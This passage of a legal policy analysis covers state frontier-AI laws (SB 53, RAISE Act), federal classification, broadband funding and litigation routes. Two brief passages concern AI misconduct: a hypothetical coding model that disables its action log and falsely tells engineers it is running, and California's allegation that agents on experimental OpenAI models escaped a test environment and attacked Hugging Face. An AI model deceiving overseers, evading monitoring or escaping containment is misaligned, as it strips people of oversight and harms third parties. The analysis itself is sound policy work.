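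The confidential filings carry more risk because developers have no right to redact them. A developer does not lose a secret by giving it to a state office, but would lose it if an official published it. *Monsanto* suggests that the states' confidentiality rules would then help the developer, because it could argue that it relied on them. New York's office has more discretion than California's to share these filings with other government bodies, so a dispute seems somewhat more likely there. The claim is hypothetical until a state releases a secret or announces a plan to do so.

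### Are the definitions too vague?

A law violates due process if ordinary people have to guess what it means, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it however they like. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business rules with civil penalties than in criminal laws, but they tolerate less when the vagueness may discourage speech.

xAI made this argument too. It asked whether a developer could name "the Internet" as a data source or had to list items such as the Library of Congress, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. Bernal was unconvinced. PPC Land reports that he noticed xAI using the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint, and that he did not think a list of topics was vague just because it was not exhaustive. He left the question open for a fuller record.

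The definition of catastrophic risk is more precise than most of AB 2013's terms, because it sets fixed numbers for casualties and damage and covers only three kinds of scenario. The uncertain words are "foreseeable" and "material". People could disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot that saves a trained chemist an afternoon's reading has materially contributed to the weapon the chemist then builds. But courts often apply the word "material" in securities and contract cases. The uncertainty also matters less in a safety framework, because a developer can explain there how it interprets the definition.

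Incident reporting is riskier because a developer has to decide before a deadline. The hardest words to apply are "materially increased" catastrophic risk, in the deception category. Suppose a coding model used inside the company turns off a log of its actions and then tells the engineers that the log is still running. This deception subverts monitoring and happened outside a test. But careful experts could disagree about whether it shows a materially higher risk of more than 50 deaths, and a large developer that guesses wrong could face a penalty.

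The company can protect itself by reporting when in doubt, because the reports are confidential and short. The state offices could also publish examples, and New York can write rules. A court would probably prefer those solutions to striking down the category, so a vagueness challenge to it has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding. A challenger's best evidence would be a real incident that it could not classify, or proof that competent developers had reported the same behavior differently. California's yearly summaries of incident reports might eventually provide some evidence of such differences, although they will be anonymized.

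Whom the laws cover is also somewhat unclear. Because fine-tuning counts toward the computing threshold, a start-up that slightly modifies another company's frontier model may be unsure whether it has become a frontier developer. Such a start-up would be a much more sympathetic challenger than a company with billions in revenue.

### Which objections concern disclosure

A takings claim fits the compelled-disclosure category because disclosing a trade secret destroys it. A vagueness claim fits when the unclear words define what a company must report, but not when they define which statements it may not make.

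Most Commerce Clause arguments do not fit the order's category for compelled disclosure. A developer with no business in California could raise one that does, by objecting that the state is forcing it to publish information about its work in Texas. A complaint that complying with fifty state laws costs too much does not fit, even if some of the cost comes from writing reports.

| Objection | Rough chance of success | Where it fits in section 4 |
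|---|---|---|
| The total cost of the law is excessive under *Pike* | 5% | General finding that the law is onerous |
| The state compels disclosure from a developer with no business there | 10%, for that developer only | Compelled-disclosure category |
| A published document exposes trade secrets | Under 5% | Compelled-disclosure category |
| The deception category of incident reports is vague | 10% | Compelled-disclosure category |
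| The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is vague | 5% | General finding only |

None of these objections is strong enough to put either law in the category on the strict reading of "may compel". They also add only a few percentage points to the roughly 40 percent chance that a court would strike down at least one of SB 53's disclosure duties. A reviewer who wants to list the laws for their cost could more easily call them onerous, because the order does not define the term and a burden much too small to fail *Pike* can still count as onerous.

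## How the Commerce Department could classify the two laws

The Commerce Department has probably not classified either law yet. Its evaluation of state AI laws was due on 11 March 2026, and there is no reliable report that it had been published by early December. If Commerce does publish it, both SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more likely than not to be on the list of onerous laws. Being listed would first put at risk up to about $449 million in federal broadband money for California and $377 million for New York.

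### Where the evaluation stands

On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that Commerce had produced neither the evaluation nor a notice tying broadband funds to state AI laws, which had the same deadline. Commerce did not reply to Axios's questions. In a 22 June article for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung wrote that both documents were still missing. Arielle Roth heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs the broadband program. On 30 June, she told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on the notice, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

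The latest firm evidence is from September. *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported on 3 September that NTIA still had to specify which states would lose money over "onerous" AI laws. NTIA said the next day that more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). Commerce could have published the evaluation since then without attracting much notice, but that seems unlikely because news coverage of California's broadband grant in early November was about a different set of federal conditions. It is still worth checking Commerce's website before relying on this point.

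AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* and Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) both wrongly state that Commerce published the evaluation on 11 March, and the wiki includes SB 53 among the laws the evaluation supposedly named. Axios's reporting six weeks later contradicts them. Any account of the evaluation that doesn't link to a Commerce document is suspect.

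### The options for each law

A listing under the truthful-outputs category would be the hardest to defend. The Secretary would have to rely on the duty to follow a safety framework, but developers themselves choose which filters to promise in that framework.

The compelled-disclosure category is a better fit, especially for SB 53. The Secretary could cite the constitutional doubts about SB 53's risk summaries and adopt the looser reading of "may compel". But under current precedent, neither law qualifies on the strict reading.

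The Secretary could avoid the constitutional argument by calling the laws generally onerous. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog offers one possible rationale by contrasting AI with the pork in *Ross*. It argues that a farmer can build new pens for the California market, but a developer cannot afford to train one frontier model for the Bay Area and another for everyone else, so any change that one state forces on the training process affects users everywhere. This is a serious objection to a law about how developers train models, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no training rules.

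Duplicate paperwork would be a better rationale, because large developers must send similar reports to both states and Illinois will soon add its own requirements. But the Secretary would need figures from developers showing what the duplication costs them, and the total might look small next to the cost of training a frontier model.

A referral to the Task Force requires a plausible legal claim. The Secretary could also refer a law without calling it onerous. That referral alone would not cost the state broadband money, because section 5 of the order withholds it only from states with "onerous AI laws". A Secretary might choose this option if they thought one paragraph of SB 53 was unconstitutional but the law as a whole was cheap to obey. Politically, though, officials who think a law deserves a lawsuit will probably want to call it onerous too.

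The order also lets the Secretary identify laws that promote AI innovation. SB 53's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers could use, fits this description. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But the disclosure duties exist to reduce catastrophic risk, and it would be hard to argue that they promote innovation directly.

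Finally, the Secretary could leave both laws out and focus on laws about algorithmic discrimination, which are closer to Trump's complaint in section 1. That would avoid a weak constitutional finding, but it would disappoint congressional critics of the RAISE Act and leave developers unsure whether the administration objected to the laws or had not yet considered them.

### Political signals

The most direct evidence about SB 53 is the November 2025 draft of the order, which criticized the law by name as burdensome, although the White House removed that passage before Trump signed the order. California has also enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), so Commerce would probably list at least one California law even if it left out SB 53.

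The most direct evidence about the RAISE Act is a February 2026 letter in which Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy asked the Commerce Secretary to list it. They also asked the Secretary to list Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 and New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to check AI hiring tools for disparate impact. They did not mention SB 53, but the omission is weak evidence about California's law because they were writing about their home states and said their list was not comprehensive.

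The letter is a better guide to what members of Congress want than to how Commerce should classify the RAISE Act. Apart from its mistake about audits, it quotes critics who called the act a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime". Those critics were writing in May 2025 about a bill that could stop a developer from releasing a model, and New York has since removed that power. The letter also objects that the act covers models operated only partly in New York, which is true of the current text. But this Commerce Clause argument would support a general finding or a referral more readily than it would place the act in either of the order's two categories. The letter does not argue that the act requires models to alter truthful outputs or unconstitutionally compels speech.

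The White House's opposition to a Utah bill is probably more revealing. In February 2026 it reportedly told Utah legislators that it opposed HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill resembled SB 53 and Utah is a Republican state, so the White House can't be objecting only to California or to Democrats. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening in other Republican states to change AI bills it disliked.

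Other signs suggest the Commerce Department may show restraint. In March, the White House published a four-page legislative framework asking Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". Jung sees this as a shift from fighting the states through agencies to seeking a federal statute, which would make the evaluation less urgent. The phrase "undue burdens" also leaves room for state laws that impose only modest burdens, though the White House did not say whether it considers SB 53's burdens undue.

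In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar state laws targeting AI model development for three years. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. So even some lawmakers who want to displace SB 53 would replace it with similar federal duties. They object to states imposing such duties separately, and a Secretary who shared that view could make a case that SB 53 is onerous but would have a weak case that its disclosures are unconstitutional.

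Trump's own June order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, is harder to interpret. It set up a framework under which developers work with the government to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" and give the government access to it. Tech Policy Press reported that the framework is voluntary and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. Trump had canceled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version of the text. PBS quoted him as saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

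The June order makes it harder for Commerce to dismiss SB 53 as a response to imaginary dangers, since the administration now wants to examine powerful models itself. But the federal program is voluntary and SB 53 is mandatory, so Commerce could call the program "minimally burdensome" by comparison. That comparison would be more persuasive if the public could read the framework, which was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The article describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

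Colorado has repealed its original act, the only state law that Trump criticized in the order. Commerce therefore needs other prominent examples, and the two frontier laws are obvious candidates.

The estimates below assume that Commerce will publish an evaluation. They are judgments about politics more than law and could easily be off by fifteen points.

| Main classification | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
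|---|---|---|
| Truthful-outputs category | 5% | 5% |
| Compelled-disclosure category | 35% | 25% |
| Generally onerous, in neither category | 25% | 30% |
| Praised for promoting innovation | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Omitted, or only referred to the Task Force | 30% | 35% |

### The broadband money

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. States first use their allocations to build networks. The rest is called non-deployment money because states had expected to spend it on things other than construction. The order tells Commerce to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment money, as far as federal law allows.

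| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Total allocation | $1,864 million | $665 million |
| Cost of building networks | $1,415 million | $287 million |
| Left over | $449 million | $377 million |
| Share left over | 24% | 57% |

The California figures come from NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026), updated in July 2026, and the New York figures from NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal New York Overview* (2026), updated in December 2025. New York has less money overall, but a much larger share of it is at risk. The construction money should be safe from the AI condition. New York has already begun spending its $287 million, according to Telecompetitor's *New York details its $542M broadband plan, including $287M in BEAD awards*.

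These figures are ceilings, because neither state has the leftover money yet and NTIA has started to redirect some of it. In September, NTIA still expected about $21 billion to remain nationally, and it announced a new round of construction for homes and businesses that the first round had missed. It will cap each state's spending in the new round using the number of newly eligible locations and the state's average cost per location. New York's average was $5,421, so if NTIA found 10,000 more eligible locations there, the cap would be about $54 million, leaving roughly $323 million for other uses. The order's penalty covers non-deployment funds, so it may not apply to money that moves into construction, though NTIA has not confirmed this.

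A listing might also cost the states nothing for a while, because no state can spend the money on other purposes until NTIA issues its guidance. NTIA postponed the guidance in March, a week before it was due, according to StateScoop. In September, six senators from both parties wrote to Commerce and NTIA asking for it (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The delay also hurts states with no AI laws, which gives Republican senators a reason to want the matter settled.

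California could lose its money even if Commerce left out SB 53, because listing any other California law would have the same effect. New York could face a similar problem, since the letter to Commerce asks the Secretary to list Local Law 144. But that law is a city ordinance and section 4 covers state laws, so it is doubtful that New York State should lose money over it.

### How California handled another funding condition

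A recent dispute over broadband grants shows how a state might respond. Condition 50 of NTIA's BEAD grants bars a state that takes the money from enforcing its broadband regulations for 14 years against any internet provider that receives funding. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) notes that this includes laws the state has not passed yet. Consumer advocates urged Governor Gavin Newsom to refuse.

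California took the $1.4 billion anyway but disputed the condition, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). The state said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic. Two days later, a letter from the state's utility regulator had not persuaded NTIA, according to the headline of *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

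The order makes a state with an onerous AI law ineligible for the leftover BEAD funds, so the state would have no grant to accept and might have to repeal the law or sue. If NTIA instead offered the funds on condition that California stop enforcing SB 53, California might accept them and dispute the condition later.

The order's treatment of other federal grants is closer to Condition 50. Agencies must review their discretionary grants and decide whether they can require states either not to enact conflicting AI laws or to make a binding promise not to enforce them while the grant lasts. These grants could eventually involve far more money than BEAD. The condition also does not depend entirely on the Commerce evaluation, because it can cover any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy. Each agency would need authority from Congress to impose it, and a grant for highway repairs, for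 example, has little to do with reports on AI risk.

### The FCC's disclosure proceeding

Publication would also require the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding within 90 days to consider a national disclosure rule for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly reporting and disclosure laws, so they would be the natural targets of such a rule even if Commerce had not listed them.

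Opening a proceeding would not displace any state law. The FCC would have to propose a rule, take comments, adopt it and show that Congress gave it power over AI models. Showing that power looks difficult because the agency's main statute concerns communication by wire and radio. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* cites a 2016 case in which a federal appeals court overturned the FCC's attempt to preempt North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting city-owned broadband networks, even though broadband is much closer to the agency's usual work.

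The two assignments also conflict. If the Secretary declared that the First Amendment bars California from requiring developers to describe catastrophic risks, AI companies could cite that finding to challenge an FCC rule requiring similar descriptions, because the First Amendment also binds the federal government. An administration that wants a national disclosure standard therefore has a good reason to call SB 53 onerous or duplicative rather than unconstitutional.

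Even without preemption, an FCC standard could reduce duplicate paperwork for developers if California and New York accepted it in place of their own incident-reporting rules.

### Could a state challenge a listing?

A state probably could not challenge merely being listed, but it would have a good case against losing money as a result. The order creates no right to sue, so the state would need to use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts review federal agencies' decisions. In a case like this one, the act allows review only of final agency action, which normally means a decision with legal consequences.

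Baker Botts points out that a listing alone does not invalidate a law. *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) suggests that a court would dismiss a challenge at that stage. Massachusetts had lost a seat in Congress after the Commerce Secretary included overseas federal employees in the census totals, but the Supreme Court held that the Secretary's report was not final because the President could still change the figures. A referral to the Task Force seems even less final, because the Task Force is free to ignore it.

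Whether a state could challenge an onerous label in court is less clear, because under the order the label makes the state ineligible for broadband money. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court let Oregon ranchers challenge a wildlife agency's opinion even though another agency controlled their water, because the opinion had direct legal consequences for what that other agency could do. California could make the same argument if NTIA treated the Commerce list as binding. Waiting for the NTIA notice that denies the funds would be safer, since that notice would be final and the injury would be obvious.

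The state's best argument would then be that Congress never set this condition. Representative Doris Matsui of California told Roth in June that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the program. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, partly because drunk driving makes highways dangerous. The link between rural broadband and a report on biological weapons is much less clear.

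NTIA could reply that AI and broadband depend on each other, which Roth called a "symbiotic relationship", and that the BEAD statute gives the agency discretion over how states spend leftover money. Lawmakers had already asked NTIA in a December 2025 letter to explain how it interpreted that statute (U.S. Senate, 2025). They quoted the agency as saying publicly, nine days before Trump signed the order, that it was assuming states would "get to use their BEAD savings". Discretion over what states may buy does not obviously include the power to exclude states because of their AI laws. Condition 50, by contrast, concerns the companies and services that BEAD pays for.

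A state could also challenge Commerce's reasoning, because courts can set aside agency decisions that rest on a serious factual mistake. If Commerce repeated the mistaken claim that the RAISE Act requires annual audits and NTIA then withheld $377 million, New York would have an easy first argument. Overall, there is perhaps a 10 percent chance that a court would overturn a listing alone and a 70 percent chance that it would block a funding cut based on a listing.

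### What a well-reasoned entry would contain

A good entry for SB 53 would identify the exact text it evaluates, deal with each category separately and cite the provision behind each finding. Its core might read like this:

> SB 53 does not require a model to alter its outputs. A large developer must follow its published safety framework, but it chooses the safeguards and may revise them. Most of the act's disclosure duties concern facts about a developer's own products and practices, but the duty to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments also requires predictions and opinions. *X Corp.* and *Sanchez* raise a substantial First Amendment question about that duty, while *Stolfi* supports it. On current precedent, the Department does not conclude that the duty would violate the Constitution.

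The Secretary could reach the opposite conclusion in the last sentence, but would then have to explain why *Stolfi* does not apply and whether the objection extends to the rest of the act. If the Secretary relied on the looser reading of "may compel", the Secretary should say so in the entry, because that reading would add to the list many disclosure laws that courts would probably uphold.

To assess burden, Commerce could ask each large frontier developer how many staff hours SB 53 has added since January 2026, excluding the safety testing and publication it already did. Commerce would compare the added hours with the developer's size and with the law's benefits, including any incidents California learned about through the reports. A finding that SB 53 is onerous would be credible if the added work was large or if the state's forms duplicated federal ones. Without such figures, the Secretary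 would mainly be expressing a preference for having no state law.

A referral would need its own paragraph naming the provision, the legal claim and the remedy. A court can sever the risk summary requirement from the rest of SB 53, so even a Secretary who thought it unconstitutional would have grounds to refer only that requirement.

The entry for the RAISE Act should cite the text as amended in March 2026 and include any new rules from New York's AI office. Because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, an entry published before then would have to estimate compliance costs from forecasts or from experience with SB 53.

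## How the Justice Department or a developer could challenge the laws in court

Developers must obey SB 53 and the RAISE Act until a court blocks them or the states change them, regardless of how the Commerce Department classifies them. The strongest challenge is the First Amendment objection to the risk summaries, which a developer could bring. The Justice Department would struggle to bring it alone, because the right not to speak belongs to the developers and the statute the department used against Colorado in April 2026 does not cover free speech. As of early December 2026, no federal lawsuit against either law has been reported.

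### The Task Force does not need a referral

According to Baker Botts, the Task Force can affect a state law only after Commerce refers the law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. Until a court grants the injunction, a company that stopped publishing its safety framework because the Task Force had filed a complaint would still risk California's penalty.

The first step, a Commerce listing, is optional because section 3 of the order lets the Task Force challenge any state AI law that conflicts with the order's policy. On 9 January 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi repeated that broad instruction in the memo that created the Task Force, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), without mentioning Commerce. She told the Task Force to consult four White House advisers about state laws that "warrant challenge". A request from one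 of them could therefore lead to a lawsuit as easily as a Commerce listing. The department joined the Colorado case although Commerce had published nothing by then.

Even an injunction might help only the company that wins it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably cannot grant relief broader than the parties in the case need. If xAI alone won an injunction against SB 53's requirement to submit risk summaries, California could still demand them from Google until an appeals court set a precedent. An injunction for the United States would probably be broader, because it would be challenging the law as a whole.

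### The Colorado case

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026 to stop Senate Bill 24-205, the state's algorithmic discrimination law, before it took effect on 30 June. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes four claims:

- *First Amendment.* xAI would have to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit Colorado's view of fairness, and the act's disclosure duties compel speech.
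- *Commerce Clause.* The act covers any system that affects even one Colorado resident, and could force xAI to retrain its model for the whole country.
- *Vagueness.* Terms such as "reasonable care" and "algorithmic discrimination" do not tell developers what they must do.
- *Equal protection.* The act exempts systems that companies use to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, which xAI considers an unjustified classification by race and other characteristics.

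The Justice Department moved to intervene on 24 April, and the court allowed it. Its complaint had two counts, both based on equal protection. In the first, the department argues that liability for unintentional disparate impact pushes developers to adjust their models with race and sex in mind. It considers such adjustments intentional discrimination in hiring or admissions, where one applicant's gain is another's loss. In the second, it argues that the diversity exemption openly permits such discrimination.

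Officials talked more about outputs in public statements than in the complaint. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate objected in the Justice Department (2026) announcement to laws that "force AI models to produce false results". David Sacks posted that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. In the complaint, however, distorted outputs matter because they lead to discrimination. A law can fit the truthful-outputs category without being illegal, so the department's lawyers needed a constitutional claim that fit the same facts. They had one in Colorado because the act was about discrimination.

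It is unclear whether the Task Force was behind the intervention. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) notes that the announcement did not mention the Task Force and that the complaint did not raise the act's effects on interstate commerce, the first ground for a challenge listed in the order. But the complaint cites the order, so the intervention was at least part of the same policy.

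### An agreed pause, not a ruling

On the day of the intervention, the parties also asked the court to suspend the case. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, the parties said in their motion that Weiser did not intend to write rules under the act until the legislative session ended, or to enforce it until the rules were finished.

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request three days later. His two-page order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), has three main parts:

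- Weiser may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future motion for a preliminary injunction.
- The same protection applies to any law that replaced or amended the act during that legislative session.
- xAI must file its motion within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.

Chung reasoned that a pause would save the parties money and would not harm xAI, which did not oppose it. He did not consider whether any of xAI's claims was likely to succeed, because xAI had not yet filed the motion that would raise that question.

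Colorado agreed to the order, but some accounts make it sound like a defeat for the state. These include NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) and the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, which describes an order "blocking the state". The wording is defensible, since the order does prohibit enforcement. But because Colorado agreed to it, the order is not evidence that the act, let alone SB 53, is unconstitutional. Cooper and colleagues make a smaller mistake when they describe the agreement as one not to enforce the act against xAI. The order has no such limit, so it protects other companies too.

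Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported that the bill omits the diversity provision the Justice Department had challenged. The department's second count therefore seems to have no provision left to challenge. The first could survive only if the remaining liability still pushes developers to adjust their models by race or sex. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the change may make some or all of the claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them.

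In June, the legal news site LawFuel described the case as still "technically active", and there is no report of a ruling on the merits since. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Even if it takes effect then, Weiser cannot enforce it until the agreed pause ends.

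The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado within three weeks, without winning a legal argument. But Colorado was unusually willing to give way. Polis had urged lawmakers for two years to revise the act, and he and Weiser had both publicly expressed reservations about it. California and New York seem less likely to give way. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing a frontier developer, and New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act.

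### Why an equal protection claim is hard to find here

The department entered the Colorado case under section 2000h-2, part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. This provision lets the Attorney General join a federal lawsuit over a denial of equal protection based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The department could not have used it without xAI's fourth claim. The Attorney General must also certify that the case is "of general public importance". PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law* reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed the certificate on the day of the filing.

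SB 53 and the RAISE Act distinguish between companies by computing power and revenue, not between people on any of those grounds. New York also exempts some universities. A developer with revenue of $510 million might complain that a rival with $490 million has lighter duties. Courts uphold economic distinctions like this if they have any rational basis, and it is rational to put the heaviest paperwork on the companies best able to afford it. The department also could not use section 2000h-2 to join that case.

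The chance of a serious equal protection claim against either law is close to zero. A challenger could try to argue that a safety framework indirectly makes a developer adjust its model by race or sex, but the framework concerns catastrophic risk, and neither statute addresses bias.

### Can the United States sue over a developer's rights?

To sue in its own name, the Justice Department would need a cause of action (a legal right to bring this kind of claim) and standing (an injury of its own that a court can remedy).

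A large developer would usually have both a cause of action and standing. Section 1983, a federal statute, lets private parties sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights, and a company that must write a risk summary or pay up to $1 million has an obvious injury. It can sue before breaking the law if it faces a credible threat of enforcement.

Section 1983 lets the injured party sue, but Congress has not given the Attorney General a general power to sue over violations of other people's free speech. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Mattson* (1979) would be a precedent against the department in California. The federal government had sued Montana officials over the treatment of people with intellectual disabilities in a state institution, and the court dismissed the case because Congress had not authorized the government to sue over those residents' constitutional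 rights. Congress granted that authority the following year, but only for people in institutions such as prisons and state hospitals. The Third Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a case about police abuse.

The government's best answer is *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let it get an injunction, without relying on a specific statute, against a railway strike that obstructed the mail and interstate commerce. The Biden administration used *Debs* in 2021 to challenge Texas's SB 8, an abortion ban that private citizens enforced through lawsuits. A trial judge accepted the argument and blocked the law, but an appeals court suspended the order, and the Supreme Court dismissed the government's case without deciding whether it could sue.

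The argument is weaker against SB 53 than it was against SB 8, because Texas designed SB 8 so that abortion providers would struggle to find an official to sue, while a frontier developer can sue Bonta. This also weakens the government's standing, since courts generally let one party assert another's rights only if something prevents the other from asserting them, and these developers can afford excellent lawyers.

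The government could instead claim that the laws injure it as a customer, since federal agencies buy AI models. It would then have to show that requiring developers to write safety reports makes those models noticeably more expensive or less useful, which seems unlikely.

Claims based on federal power would be easier for the Justice Department to bring, although its arguments would be weaker. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the federal government successfully challenged most of the disputed parts of an Arizona immigration law because they conflicted with federal law. To challenge SB 53 or the RAISE Act in the same way, the department would have to identify a valid federal law that conflicts with them, and no strong candidate exists yet. It could also bring a Commerce Clause claim and rely on *Debs* for the right to sue, but it would probably lose.

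If the department sued California on First Amendment grounds alone, the case would have perhaps a 20 percent chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. The chance would be slightly higher in New York, where *Mattson* does not bind the courts.

### Suing, intervening or filing a brief

If a developer sued first, the government could ask to join the case. Under the federal rules, a judge may admit a federal agency when a party's claim is based on a statute or executive order that the agency administers, but a developer's First Amendment claim would be based on the Constitution. A judge may also admit anyone whose own claim shares a legal question with the case, but the department would then need its own claim and would face the same problem with its cause of action. Standing would be less of an obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *Town of Chester v. Laroe Estates* (2017) that a party who intervenes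 as of right needs separate standing only if it seeks relief that the plaintiff has not requested, and a court might apply the same logic to a party that joins with the judge's permission.

A supporting brief avoids both problems. Federal law lets the Justice Department send lawyers to present the government's interests in any federal or state court, and they can make any legal argument. But the department would not control the case, so if the developer settled, as companies often do with regulators, the department could not continue it alone.

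| Route | What the government needs | Arguments it could make | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own lawsuit | A cause of action and standing | Commerce Clause or preemption, and doubtfully the First Amendment | The easiest claims to bring are the weakest |
| Intervention | A developer's lawsuit, and normally a claim of its own | Equal protection under the 1964 act, or another claim if the judge agrees | The laws don't classify people by race or sex |
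| Supporting brief | A developer's lawsuit | Any, including the First Amendment | The developer controls the case |

The brief is the most realistic route for the First Amendment objection. The department might still prefer its own lawsuit for political reasons, since a complaint against California, even one that a judge later dismissed, would get more attention than a brief.

### Which developers might sue

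xAI is the most obvious candidate, because it has already sued over AI laws in both California and Colorado. It also has a reason to wait, because the Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013, California's training-data law, could make a challenge to SB 53 much easier or much harder. That case shows how slow this route can be, too. Eleven months after xAI sued, the law was still in force.

Other large developers are less inclined to sue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. The advocacy group CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply with the training-data law while xAI challenged it. Both companies also support a comprehensive federal AI bill that Congress has not passed, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). A company that wants one national law may find lobbying cheaper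 than litigation, and less embarrassing if it has praised the state law. It could still sue, but a judge might be skeptical if it asked for an emergency injunction against duties it had recently welcomed.

A trade group could spare its members that embarrassment by suing on their behalf, which it can do if at least one of them could have sued alone. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, has done this repeatedly. In its latest California case, over mental health warnings on social media, it argues that the state cannot force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. But a trade group would probably bring a facial challenge, which is harder to win.

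A start-up that had trained one frontier model might be unable to challenge the laws in court. It would face no penalty under either law, so it would have trouble showing a credible threat of enforcement.

There is perhaps a 40 percent chance that a developer or trade group will sue over at least one of the two laws by the end of 2027, and a 15 percent chance that the Justice Department will bring its own suit. Both figures are guesses about strategy and could be badly wrong. A Ninth Circuit victory for xAI would make a suit by a developer or trade group considerably more likely.

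### California's case against OpenAI

A developer can also wait until the state enforces a law against it, then argue in its defense that the law is unconstitutional. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, concerns the kind of danger SB 53 addresses, but it may not give OpenAI an opportunity to challenge that law. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws in its caption, not SB 53.

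The state alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. Barmann reported OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

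One of the two laws is California's public nuisance statute, which lets the state demand an end to a danger that affects the public. The other is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the ban on "unlawful" practices generally lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, SB 53 could enter the case through this law. The state already alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and made misleading claims about safety. These allegations resemble violations of SB 53's duties to follow a framework and not to mislead people. A reviewer would need to check whether the unfair competition claim relies on SB 53 before calling the case an enforcement of the act.

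Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, whereas he wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Also, a cyberattack that injured nobody might be a reportable incident under SB 53 only if the model had deceived its developer. An SB 53 claim is still plausible. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the act in connection with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI rejected the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

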